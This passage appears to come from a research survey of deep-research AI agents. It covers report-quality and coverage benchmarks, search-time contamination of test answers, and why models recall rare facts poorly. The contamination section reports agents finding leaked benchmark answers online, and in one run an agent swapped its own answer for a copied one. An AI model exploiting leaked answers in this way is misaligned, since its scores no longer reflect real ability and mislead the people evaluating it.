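| **Reasoning with search** | | | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.22 | 4.44 | 5.58 | 5.10 | 5.45 | 5.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.07 | 6.92 | 7.62 | 6.41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.50 | 6.05 | 6.91 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.62 |
| **Deep research** | | | | | | |
| WebThinker | 4.38 | 4.74 | 5.87 | 6.09 | 6.38 | 5.98 |
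| Qwen3-235B | 4.22 | 4.80 | 5.66 | 6.44 | 7.90 | 6.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.66 | 5.56 | 6.28 | 5.90 | 7.61 | 6.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.51 | 5.31 | 6.05 | 5.96 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| OpenAI | 4.79 | 5.33 | 6.33 | 6.97 | 6.89 | 6.50 |

Search greatly improved the information scores, but the reasoning models scored higher on report quality without it. GPT-5.2's average quality score barely changed with search, from 6.99 to 6.91, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 6.64 to 6.07 and Qwen's from 6.45 to 5.58. The size of the drop seems to depend on how well a model handles the extra material.

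Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can blur the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument. A 2026 error analysis by Yu and colleagues partly fits this. A GPT-5 judge examined 100 runs from each of two research frameworks. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, drifted from the user's request in 51 runs as the collected text piled up. Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7, but in 80 it filled gaps with content that its sources didn't support, and in 23 it overlooked contradictions or relied too heavily on one source. Only 44 Open Deep Research runs and 13 Step Deep Research runs had none of these errors. Because the frameworks ran on different models, it's unclear whether the framework or the model was responsible for the differences.

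The tasks probably matter as well. The specialists derived their notes from the answer and rationale of an existing exam question, so the judge rewards a report for working through a problem that already has a solution. A strong model may have learned the relevant theory in training, in which case retrieving more pages adds little to its argument. To report on Alder Fork's library, the same model would have nothing to analyse until it searched.

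The quality scores also don't measure factual accuracy. A closed-book report can score highly for structure while most of its claims fail the separate check. Low integrity scores don't necessarily mean the claims are false, because the checker uses only the sources a report cites and gives no credit for a true sentence without a usable source. The judge may also have been biased, since GPT-5.2 graded its own reports, which received the highest quality scores.

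With all seven scores weighted equally, models with ordinary search did as well as the dedicated research modes. GPT-5.2 with search came first at 6.62, ahead of OpenAI's deep research at 6.50. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.41 with search and 5.98 in its research mode, but Qwen did better in its research mode. All these models date from 2025. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

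### How much of a topic a report covers

The benchmark *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, autumn 2026) measures only coverage. The researchers chose 48 Wikipedia articles, two from each of 24 fields, including those on the Cray-1 supercomputer and the Treaty of Waitangi. From each article, a program followed links up to three steps away, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose which to keep, producing a tree of about 1,500 linked articles. The researchers took three separate sets of ten branches from each tree, which gave 144 cases. For each case, Claude wrote a natural-sounding research request and one rubric item per link, for a total of 44,102 items, or about 306 per case. The agents receive only the request.

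One request is for the history of roguelike games, a genre of dungeon-exploring video games. Its tree leads from the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, from *Rogue* to the programmer Ken Arnold, and from Arnold to curses, a software library for placing characters anywhere on a text screen. A report satisfies one item by stating that Arnold contributed to *Rogue* and another by stating that he wrote curses.

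Each item $v$ gets $x(v) = 1$ if the report fully covers it and 0 otherwise. At the end of a branch, breadth $B$ and depth $D$ both equal $x$. Everywhere else, the scores of the items one step further out, its children, also count:

$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,\overline{B}(v)$$

$$D(v) = 0.25\,x(v) + 0.75\,d(v)\,\big[0.75 + 0.25\,x(v)\big]$$

Here $\overline{B}(v)$ is the plain average of the children's breadth, and $d(v)$ is a weighted average of their depth, in which the best-covered child counts most and each following child counts half as much as the one before. Suppose curses is the only item beyond Arnold. A report that mentions his work on *Rogue* but not curses scores 0.6 for breadth and 0.25 for depth at that point. A report that mentions only curses scores 0.4 and 0.56. Breadth therefore gives more credit for the general fact, and depth for the more remote one. Over a whole case,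 breadth is the plain average of the ten branches and depth is the same kind of weighted average. Overall coverage is $\sqrt{BD}$, so a report that is weak on either one scores poorly.

These are nine of the sixteen systems that Huang and colleagues tested in 2026:

| System | How it searched | Coverage (%) | Breadth | Depth | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Built-in web search | 57.04 | 53.09 | 61.91 | 5,273 |
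| Grok 4.5 | Built-in web search | 50.98 | 49.06 | 53.69 | 1,732 |
| o3 Deep Research | Research product | 49.45 | 45.77 | 54.32 | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Fixed copy of Wikipedia | 47.94 | 46.62 | 50.37 | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Built-in web search | 47.80 | 43.13 | 53.96 | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Research product | 46.06 | 40.00 | 54.08 | 8,987 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Built-in web search | 45.50 | 42.65 | 49.44 | 1,523 |
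| Qwen3.8 Max | Built-in web search | 36.53 | 31.08 | 44.09 | 3,091 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Research product | 35.16 | 29.33 | 43.37 | 4,076 |

Claude Opus 5, with ordinary built-in search, covered more than o3 Deep Research. This is weak evidence against research modes, because o3 is a much older model. A better test would run the same model with ordinary search and in research mode. Length doesn't explain the ranking, since Perplexity's reports were five times as long as Grok's and covered less.

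The evaluation may have favored Claude somewhat, since another Claude model built the trees and wrote the rubrics. Huang and colleagues checked this by rebuilding ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company. Claude Opus 5 still came first of the four models they compared, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The results do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6 Sol.

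Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.94% when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and 36.53% when it searched the open web. The comparison favors Wikipedia because the rubrics come from it, so every item is certain to have an answer there, often in nearly the same words. An agent on the open web may read a specialist history that covers the subject better but mentions fewer of the linked articles. The two set-ups also used different research procedures, so the 11-point gap reflects at least three things: the model's access to Wikipedia, the rubric's bias toward Wikipedia's facts, and the way the agent worked.

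In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 cases, both in their Wikipedia set-up and in LangChain's Open Deep Research, a free framework that searched the live web. Coverage was 45.43% with Wikipedia and 57.11% on the web. The web version made about 134 successful searches per case, compared with 10 for the Wikipedia version, and wrote reports five times as long. This suggests that the amount of work an agent does greatly affects coverage, so Qwen's result doesn't show that web search is worse for coverage.

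Reports often omit or only partly cover material that the agents found. In a test on a different sample of 24 cases, Huang and colleagues graded the text that seven models had retrieved from Wikipedia and the models' finished reports in the same way. Of the items that the retrieved text fully covered, 47% were no longer fully covered in the report. Items further from the main topic were lost more often. Qwen3.8 Max, which kept more than any other model, retained 88% of items one step from the main topic, 63% at two steps and 46% at three. The update rule $U$ and the writing step $G$ can cause this loss. Some of it is sensible selection, since a good report shouldn't include everything its author read, but the rubric can't distinguish selection from carelessness.

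The benchmark doesn't penalise false statements, because the judge checks only whether each expected fact appears. Its topics are also easier to research than a niche subject such as a small-town library, since each has a detailed Wikipedia article with many links.

### Missed searches and failed calculations

An agent can also miss facts because it never ran the search that would have found them. In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue that this searching, and the reasoning that goes with it, defines deep research better than the long report does. By their rule of thumb, a question counts as deep research if an expert would need at least ten searches and more than ten minutes to answer it. Whether a question qualifies can depend on what is already online. Compiling a list of Oscar-winning films based on books by women takes real work unless someone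 has already published that list.

The LiveDRBench benchmark has 100 tasks and grades lists of claims instead of prose. Many tasks give a material's measured properties and ask for the material and the paper that reports them. Answers are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of an agent's claims that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct claims that it found. A correct material with the wrong paper scores zero, since the agent may have guessed or remembered the material.

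In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's deep research scored 0.55, Perplexity's 0.33 and Gemini's 0.24. OpenAI's agent had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.52, so it missed nearly half of what it should have found. On the materials questions, it scored 0.74 for naming the paper and 0.50 for naming the material, but 0.31 when it had to get both right.

The ICLR version of *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) added a count of necessary queries, the smallest set of searches that would uncover everything a task asks for. OpenAI's agent covered 66.0% of them, the open-source agent DeepResearcher 53.4%, Perplexity's agent 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%. The paper concludes that agents run only about half the searches they need.

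Running more searches didn't guarantee better coverage. Gemini's agent ran about 63 queries per task and DeepResearcher about 10, yet DeepResearcher covered slightly more of the necessary queries. Many of Gemini's queries must have repeated earlier ones or strayed from the task. These scores are for 2025 products, and Google, OpenAI and Perplexity have released newer models since.

Some research questions require a calculation as well as the right documents. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) presents DEEPSYNTH, a test whose 120 tasks require agents to combine official data from 67 countries. One task is to find which countries outside ASEAN, a group of South-East Asian states, had regained 95% of their 2019 visitor numbers to Singapore by 2023, and whether people travelled mainly for business or tourism. No single page contains the answer, which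 is a small table that a program can mark.

In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 deep research reached an F1 of only 8.97 out of 100 and got three of the 120 tasks completely right. A more lenient LLM judge, which accepted small numerical differences, gave it 17.5. In February 2026, GPT-5.2-Pro scored 8.70 without any tools, almost as high as the older model with search. Paul and colleagues didn't run a newer research agent, so their results don't measure how far agents have improved since.

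They also examined 32 failed runs of OWL, an open-source framework running on GPT-4.1. In 15, the agent had not reached the right source, and in 16 it had the right information but drew the wrong conclusion. Planning was another weakness. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the steps of a solution without the intermediate answers, its F1 rose from 3.46 to 9.36.

All four systems in the regional comparison scored zero on tasks about Africa. Paul and colleagues suspect that the models' training data has too little on the region. But there were only about ten of these tasks, and scores from so few tasks are unreliable. For example, o3 deep research got its best regional score, 25, on South America, which had only about six tasks.

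### When the test answers are online

An agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers, which researchers call search-time contamination. The term refers to leaked test questions, not to machine-made or false pages.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025 and checked how often they retrieved copies of the test questions from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They did so for about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam and about 1% from SimpleQA. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, then switched to a different one it found in the dataset. Blocking Hugging Face cut accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. With about 3% of questions affected, that comes to roughly half a point over a whole benchmark.

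That is a lower estimate, because copies also exist elsewhere. When Han and colleagues instead limited the search to pages older than the benchmark, agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than unrestricted agents did. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page, so the problem varied between products.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched more widely, including exam-preparation sites and forums. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, Alibaba's agent, on six sets of medical questions and used a language model to detect pages that contained both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the agent could find answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions. Once it had seen the answer, it was right 97.5% of the time. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the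 question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA.

The effect on total scores was much smaller than these figures suggest, because a leak helps only if the model would otherwise have been wrong. Tongyi already scored 89.0% on MedQA without search and 91.3% with it, so leaks can't have added much. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it. If their 4% means percentage points, leaks account for less than half of that gain. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard.

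All of these are short-answer tests. A leaked answer helps an agent less when it has to write a report, because it can't copy several hundred rubric items from one page. DEER is the most exposed of the report benchmarks, because its tasks come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions and answers have circulated online. Specialists rewrote the questions, which makes the originals harder to find, but an agent that did find one could also read the reasoning behind its answer. Yet the searching systems in DEER scored lower on analysis than the same models without search, so leaks are unlikely to have given them a large advantage. DEEPSYNTH is designed so that no single page contains an answer, and Java and colleagues can replace their questions as new papers appear. The problem is different for DRBench Pro, because its reference facts are in Wikipedia and finding them there is part of the task.

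## Why models recall niche topics poorly

Language models recall rare facts poorly because they learn a fact from the training documents that contain it, and most facts appear in very few. In OpenAI's tests, web search removed the most errors from biographies, where much of the answer consists of rare facts.

### What makes a topic niche

A niche topic is one that appears rarely in a model's training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, write this as a threshold. A question $q$ is long-tail if the frequency $f$ of the entity it asks about (a person, place or thing) is no higher than some number $\tau$:

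$$f(e_q) \le \tau$$

The value of $\tau$ is a convention. Zhang and colleagues put frequencies of 10 to 100 in the long tail and call anything above 10,000 frequent. Whether a topic is niche also depends on the model, since a topic can be niche for a model trained mostly on English and common for one trained on Arabic.

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) instead defines a statement as long-tail if a language model gives it a low probability. Researchers can apply this definition without seeing the training data, but it can't help explain why models recall long-tail facts poorly, because it makes poor recall almost true by definition. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) found no agreed definition and treat rarity as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail.

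People often use "niche" for topics that interest few people, have few web pages or involve facts that are hard to find. Each of these can occur without the others:

| Case | Rare in training data? | Few people interested? | Few web pages now? | Hard to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A national election held after the training data ends | Yes | No | No | No |
| The wording of a standard software licence | No | Yes | No | No |
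| A popular online game whose fan sites closed after crawlers had copied them, leaving one good page | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which Shakespeare play uses the word "snow" least often | No | No | No | Yes |
| The Alder Fork library | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Programmers paste the licence into a huge number of files that hardly anyone reads. In the Shakespeare case, the topic is common, but there may be no page that gives the answer, so an agent would have to count. Alder Fork fits the usual pattern. A town that interests few people gets few pages, and few of those reach the training data.

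Because of this overlap, researchers often use Wikipedia page views as a substitute for frequency. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) tested this substitute by training small models on a copy of Wikipedia with every entity mention labelled, which allowed an exact count of what each model had seen. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer was the best predictor of a correct answer, ahead of page views. A famous subject can therefore have niche facts. For example, thousands of documents mention Dante, but very few might connect him with a particular landlord.

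### What happens in training

Badhe and colleagues explain that the expected size of the training update for a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency. A model trains on a fact many times, in many wordings, if the fact appears in 10,000 documents. If it appears in only two, updates from millions of other documents can undo the change to the model's parameters.

Training also rewards plausible guesses, because a model with little information about a topic lowers its average error by predicting whatever is usual. In an example from Badhe and colleagues, a model may call someone born in 18th-century France a peasant, because that is more likely than any specific occupation. The Carnegie grant in the closed-book answer about Alder Fork is the same kind of error.

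A model can't avoid the problem by working the fact out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses founding years as an example. Even if a model can narrow a founding year to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and choosing among them takes about 9 bits of information, since $2^9 = 512$. The model's parameters have to store those 9 bits for every such fact.

Badhe and colleagues list further obstacles. The tokeniser often splits rare names into many tokens, which makes the names harder to learn. When the model writes an answer, common settings discard the least likely next tokens, which may include the correct one.

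### The early evidence

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, November 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the question's main entity and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count is a rough measure, because only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question. Even so, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 matching documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

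Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the rarest facts, and so were models given the right paragraph. To test whether having more relevant training documents causes better recall, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every document relevant to a chosen set of questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained it again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

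*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities whose Wikipedia page views vary widely. Larger models did better overall, but nearly all the improvement came from questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. These scores include some correct guesses, because a model can often infer someone's country from their name.

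The two teams differed on how much size helps. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people who had the text. The same paper gives the figure as $10^{15}$ elsewhere, so the estimate shows only that the number is enormous.

### Facts seen only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect errors on rare facts even if the training data contains no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

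Suppose the training data contains ten sentences that each give someone's birthday, with five about Ada, three about Ben, one about Cleo and one about Dev. The seen-once rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the share of sentences about someone who appears only once, which here is two out of ten, or 20%. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next sentence from the same source will be about somebody new.

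A base model has completed only this first stage of training, and its developers have not yet adjusted it into a chatbot. It learns to imitate the source of its training text, so about a fifth of the birthday sentences it writes should also be about new people. It has no information about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so almost all of those sentences will be false. Its error rate will therefore be about 20%.

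The theorem makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \ge \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. With ten sentences, the term containing $N$ is far larger than 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound. With 100 million sentences and the same seen-once rate, the bound is $0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$, minus $\delta$. A well-calibrated base model would therefore get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

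That figure is an average over questions in the same proportions as the training data, so most of the questions are about people like Ada. If someone asks only about people missing from the data, nearly every date the model gives will be wrong.

In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the seen-once rate. They could weaken this relationship by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less well calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucinations.

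Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can easily avoid the bound by answering "I don't know", which doesn't count as an error. They argue that chatbots keep guessing partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The original proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption for science, where some untested ideas are more plausible than others. They found that models trained on more seen-once facts made more correct new predictions about materials and DNA. The assumption is still close to right for a library's founding date.

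The bound also doesn't explain every false statement about an obscure subject. Kalai and Vempala note that most published papers appear several times online, in catalogues and on their authors' web pages, so they suspect that models invent references because of limited capacity.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues, in *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026), measured how recall depends on model size and topic by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without search. The topics came from six fields and became narrower within each. In energy, for example, they ran from energy in general to renewable energy, rural electrification and mini-grid electrification. As a stand-in for how much training data covers a topic, the researchers used the number of works on it in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature. The counts ranged from 8.6 million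 for energy to 32 for preventing school dropout in rural areas.

The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. An automated service called SourceVerify compared each one with scholarly databases, field by field. A matching field added to the score, a contradicted one subtracted from it, and a missing one didn't count. For instance, a reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier would score

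$$\frac{0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 - 0.15}{0.75} = 0.60$$

Another language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gives the quality, from 0 to 1.

Smith and colleagues explain the results in terms of signal and interference. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the concepts overlap, and recalling one also brings up a little of the others. In a model with $N$ usable dimensions, the typical overlap between two concepts is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The model can recall a concept when its signal, which grows with its frequency in training, is stronger than this interference. A larger model has less interference, so it can recall rarer concepts.

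What matters is the ratio of signal to interference. If both depend on powers of frequency and model size, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum, which leads to the formula:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

$P$ is the number of parameters (the published coefficients make sense only if it is in billions) and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The S-shaped curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitted values are $\alpha = 1.48$, $\beta = 0.46$ and $\gamma = -5.19$. The theory suggests this form but doesn't prove it, and other curves might fit as well.

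The formula explains about 60% of the variation in quality ($R^2 = 0.599$). Model size alone accounts for 42% and topic frequency adds nearly 18%. This fit uses only 16 of the 38 models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Smith and colleagues left out models of undisclosed size and those that use only some of their parameters at a time. But quality rose with topic frequency in 37 of the 38 models.

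At the bottom of the curve, models fill in a template. Eight of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. In the middle of the curve, models often recall a real paper but get some of its details wrong.

In the middle of the curve, straight lines are a good approximation. Quality changes by about 0.08 for each tenfold change in a topic's literature and, for Llama models, by about 0.22 for each tenfold change in parameters. Energy has roughly 10,000 times as many works as mini-grid electrification, which is four tenfold steps:

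$$4 \times 0.08 = 0.32 \qquad \frac{0.32}{0.224} \approx 1.43 \qquad 10^{1.43} \approx 27$$

The narrower topic therefore lowers quality by about 0.32, and a model needs about 27 times as many parameters to make up for that. A Llama model with 15 billion parameters would have to grow to about 405 billion, the size of the largest one in the study. The estimate of 27 combines slopes from two separate fits. Using the coefficients of the curve instead gives $10^{4 \times 0.46 / 1.48}$, or about 18 times.

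The biggest weakness is the measure of frequency, $S$. A topic with millions of works gives a model millions of possible answers, so it can choose the ten most famous. For the topic with 32 works, ten references are almost a third of its works in the catalogue. Some of the effect of $S$ may therefore come from having more works to choose from, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that $S$ mixes this with frequency. Another result supports the frequency account more directly. Larger models correctly recalled papers that were less cited, with a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

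The study also covers only English-language references, and the researchers couldn't see any model's training data. Matthew Smith, the study's lead author, co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors tested SourceVerify against human ratings, and it matched them 94% of the time. All its mistakes were failures to confirm real papers, so it didn't inflate the scores by accepting invented ones.

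### Will larger models close the gap?

Models keep growing, which may reduce the problem. The 19% score on unpopular questions comes from GPT-3, a 2022 model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, reached an average quality of 0.85 in the study by Smith and colleagues.

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which separates storing a fact from being able to recall it. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, usually about 100 words. It counted as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them reversed, with the original answer moved into the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first they couldn't recall 25–33% of them. Rare facts were stored almost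 as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled.

If that holds generally, much of the gap is a problem of access, and better training methods could reduce it without larger models. But *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five open-weight models each question eight times. A fact counted as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. By this test, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Even among the 10% of facts with the most page views, each model's unknown share was at least 58%. In the Gemma 4 family, going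 from 12 billion to 31 billion parameters raised the share of reliably known facts from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic, but at least 80% remained unknown in both languages.

The models also failed on mostly the same facts, so asking a second model would rarely help. Reasoning didn't help much either. It raised the share of facts the smaller Gemma model knew in Arabic only from 6.5% to 9.0%.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Calderon and colleagues tested some of the strongest commercial models and gave them a paragraph of context before checking whether a fact was stored. Aijaz and colleagues tested smaller open models with bare questions, so those models might have recalled some of the facts counted as unknown if they had been given the right paragraph. But someone asking about a small-town library doesn't have that paragraph. Both studies also used facts from Wikipedia, which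 most developers include in their training data, whereas many niche facts appear only in places like a county newsletter.

Improving recall of niche topics by scaling up a model also takes many more parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that raising the second score to 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, 30 times as many as the model has. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still about 20 times as many.

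Larger models will probably recall many topics that are too niche for today's models, especially those that Wikipedia covers. They still won't recall events from after their training data ends, or a newsletter that the data never included. Models need search to find that information.

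## When web search fills the gap on niche topics

Web search should help most on the topics that models recall worst, because a model that can't recall a fact has the most to gain from a page that states it. But the argument depends on five conditions:

1. The model can't already answer from parametric memory.
2. A page that the agent can open states the fact.
3. The search returns that page.
4. The model reads the page correctly, and follows it where its memory disagrees.
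5. The page is right.

In the Alder Fork example, all five conditions held for the date of the flood, but the agent never found a page giving the size of the mill owner's bequest.

### A formula for the gain

Let $p$ be the chance that the search finds a page with the fact, $u$ the chance that the model then answers correctly, and $c$ its closed-book accuracy. Accuracy with search is

$$A = p\,u + (1-p)\,c$$

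The second term assumes that a model whose search fails does as well as if it had never searched. Subtracting $c$ gives the gain from searching:

$$A - c = p\,(u - c)$$

$p$ covers whether a page exists and whether the search returns it, and $u$ covers how well the model reads the page and how accurate the page is. The numbers in this table are made up to show how the formula behaves.

| Question | $p$ | $u$ | $c$ | Accuracy with search | Gain |
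|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a famous battle | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | +0.02 |
| The same, with distracting search results | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| Why Alder Fork's library moved | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.53 | +0.48 |
| Size of the mill owner's bequest | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |

Web search helps most on topics that are too rare for the model to recall but still have a page or two online. It helps very little on famous topics, which the model already remembers well, or on topics so obscure that there is nothing to find. Search can also hurt, because the model sometimes does worse with the relevant page and the other search results than it does from memory.

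Search can improve accuracy more on rare subjects than on common ones. In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) gave models a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, with a picture and a marked name, and asked for the matching English Wikipedia title. Search over Wikipedia improved the accuracy of their best model, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, by 3.8 points overall and by 18.8 points for the 5% of subjects with articles in the fewest languages.

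A version of the model that didn't reason before answering scored 4.9 points lower overall with keyword search, but 12.6 points higher on those rare subjects. It ran several searches in a row and filled its context with results it couldn't sort. On common subjects, these results obscured answers it already had, as in the second row of the table. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with an older model, GPT-3.5. Keyword search raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 30.5% on the rarest PopQA questions and lowered it from 50.3% to 42.6% on the most common ones.

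Search narrowed the gap between rare and common subjects but did not close it. With search, Pengpun and colleagues' best model identified 63.9% of the subjects with articles in the fewest languages, compared with 87.9% of all subjects.

### When the search fails

The formula underestimates how much failed searches can hurt accuracy. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% correctly in at least one of four tries. The researchers then gave the models a search tool, but removed every page that supported an answer from the collection it searched. The average fell to 6.2%, and every model did worse than it had from memory.

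So the last term needs its own accuracy, $f$, for answers after a failed search. The gain becomes

$$A - c = p\,(u - c) - (1-p)(c - f)$$

The correction matters little on a niche topic, because the model already knows few of the answers. In the made-up library example, the correction is at most $0.4 \times 0.05$, or 2 points. If the model had known the answer half the time, it could be as large as 20 points.

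The same paper introduces 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. All 11 models tested scored below 2% on these from memory. With search they scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, so search supplied nearly everything they got right. Each model still scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people solved about the same share of each set (31% and 30%). The models therefore probably got some BrowseComp questions right by guessing an answer and using search to confirm it, which doesn't work on a topic missing from the model's training data.

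### Finding the page

Search systems have trouble with rare names too. A keyword retriever such as BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. An embedding retriever, like the ranker in Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system, compares lists of numbers instead of words. It can match pages that use different words from the query, but according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), it often captures the type of thing a question asks for without clearly identifying which one. The retriever that Zhang and colleagues started from returned a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch, as the top result for a question about where Pope John XIX was born.

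Zhang and colleagues found that BM25's top ten passages contained the answer to 62.6% of PopQA questions about the rarest subjects, compared with 52.3% to 55.0% for four embedding retrievers. On questions about frequent subjects, the embedding retrievers reached at least 80%, compared with 53.8% for BM25. Extra training on rare names raised one embedding retriever to 74.5% on the rarest group, but it still failed on names with unusual characters or spellings, where matching the exact word works better.

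Specialist fields have the same problem. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tested systems that suggest standard medical codes for a clinical note. Its best word-matching method put the right code in the top ten suggestions 43.9% of the time when the code appeared in more than ten earlier notes, but only 7.7% of the time when it appeared in one or two.

Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, call such systematic misses blind spots. For each subject $x$, they took a set $T_x$ of related subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used each one's Wikipedia paragraph as a query. The retriever had to rank the paragraph about $x$ against 799 paragraphs on subjects unconnected to the query. A subject's score is the share of queries that put it in the top $k$:

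$$\text{RPS}_k(x) = \frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t \in T_x} \text{Hit}_k(x,t)$$

With $k = 50$, random ranking would score $50/800$, or about 6%. Contriever, a widely used embedding retriever, averaged about 11%. This score doesn't measure how often ordinary searches fail, since few people would look for a particular church by searching for a paragraph about Romanesque architecture. More usefully, the misses are predictable. A simple program could estimate a subject's score from the numbers the retriever assigns to it, before anyone ran a search.

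Taghavi and colleagues sampled subjects at random and didn't sort them by popularity, so their results don't show directly that rarer subjects score lower. Their remedy adds Wikipedia text about the hard-to-find names to the indexed documents. It improved the rankings of all eight retrievers on average, but it can't help much with a library that has no Wikipedia article.

### How much a better search is worth

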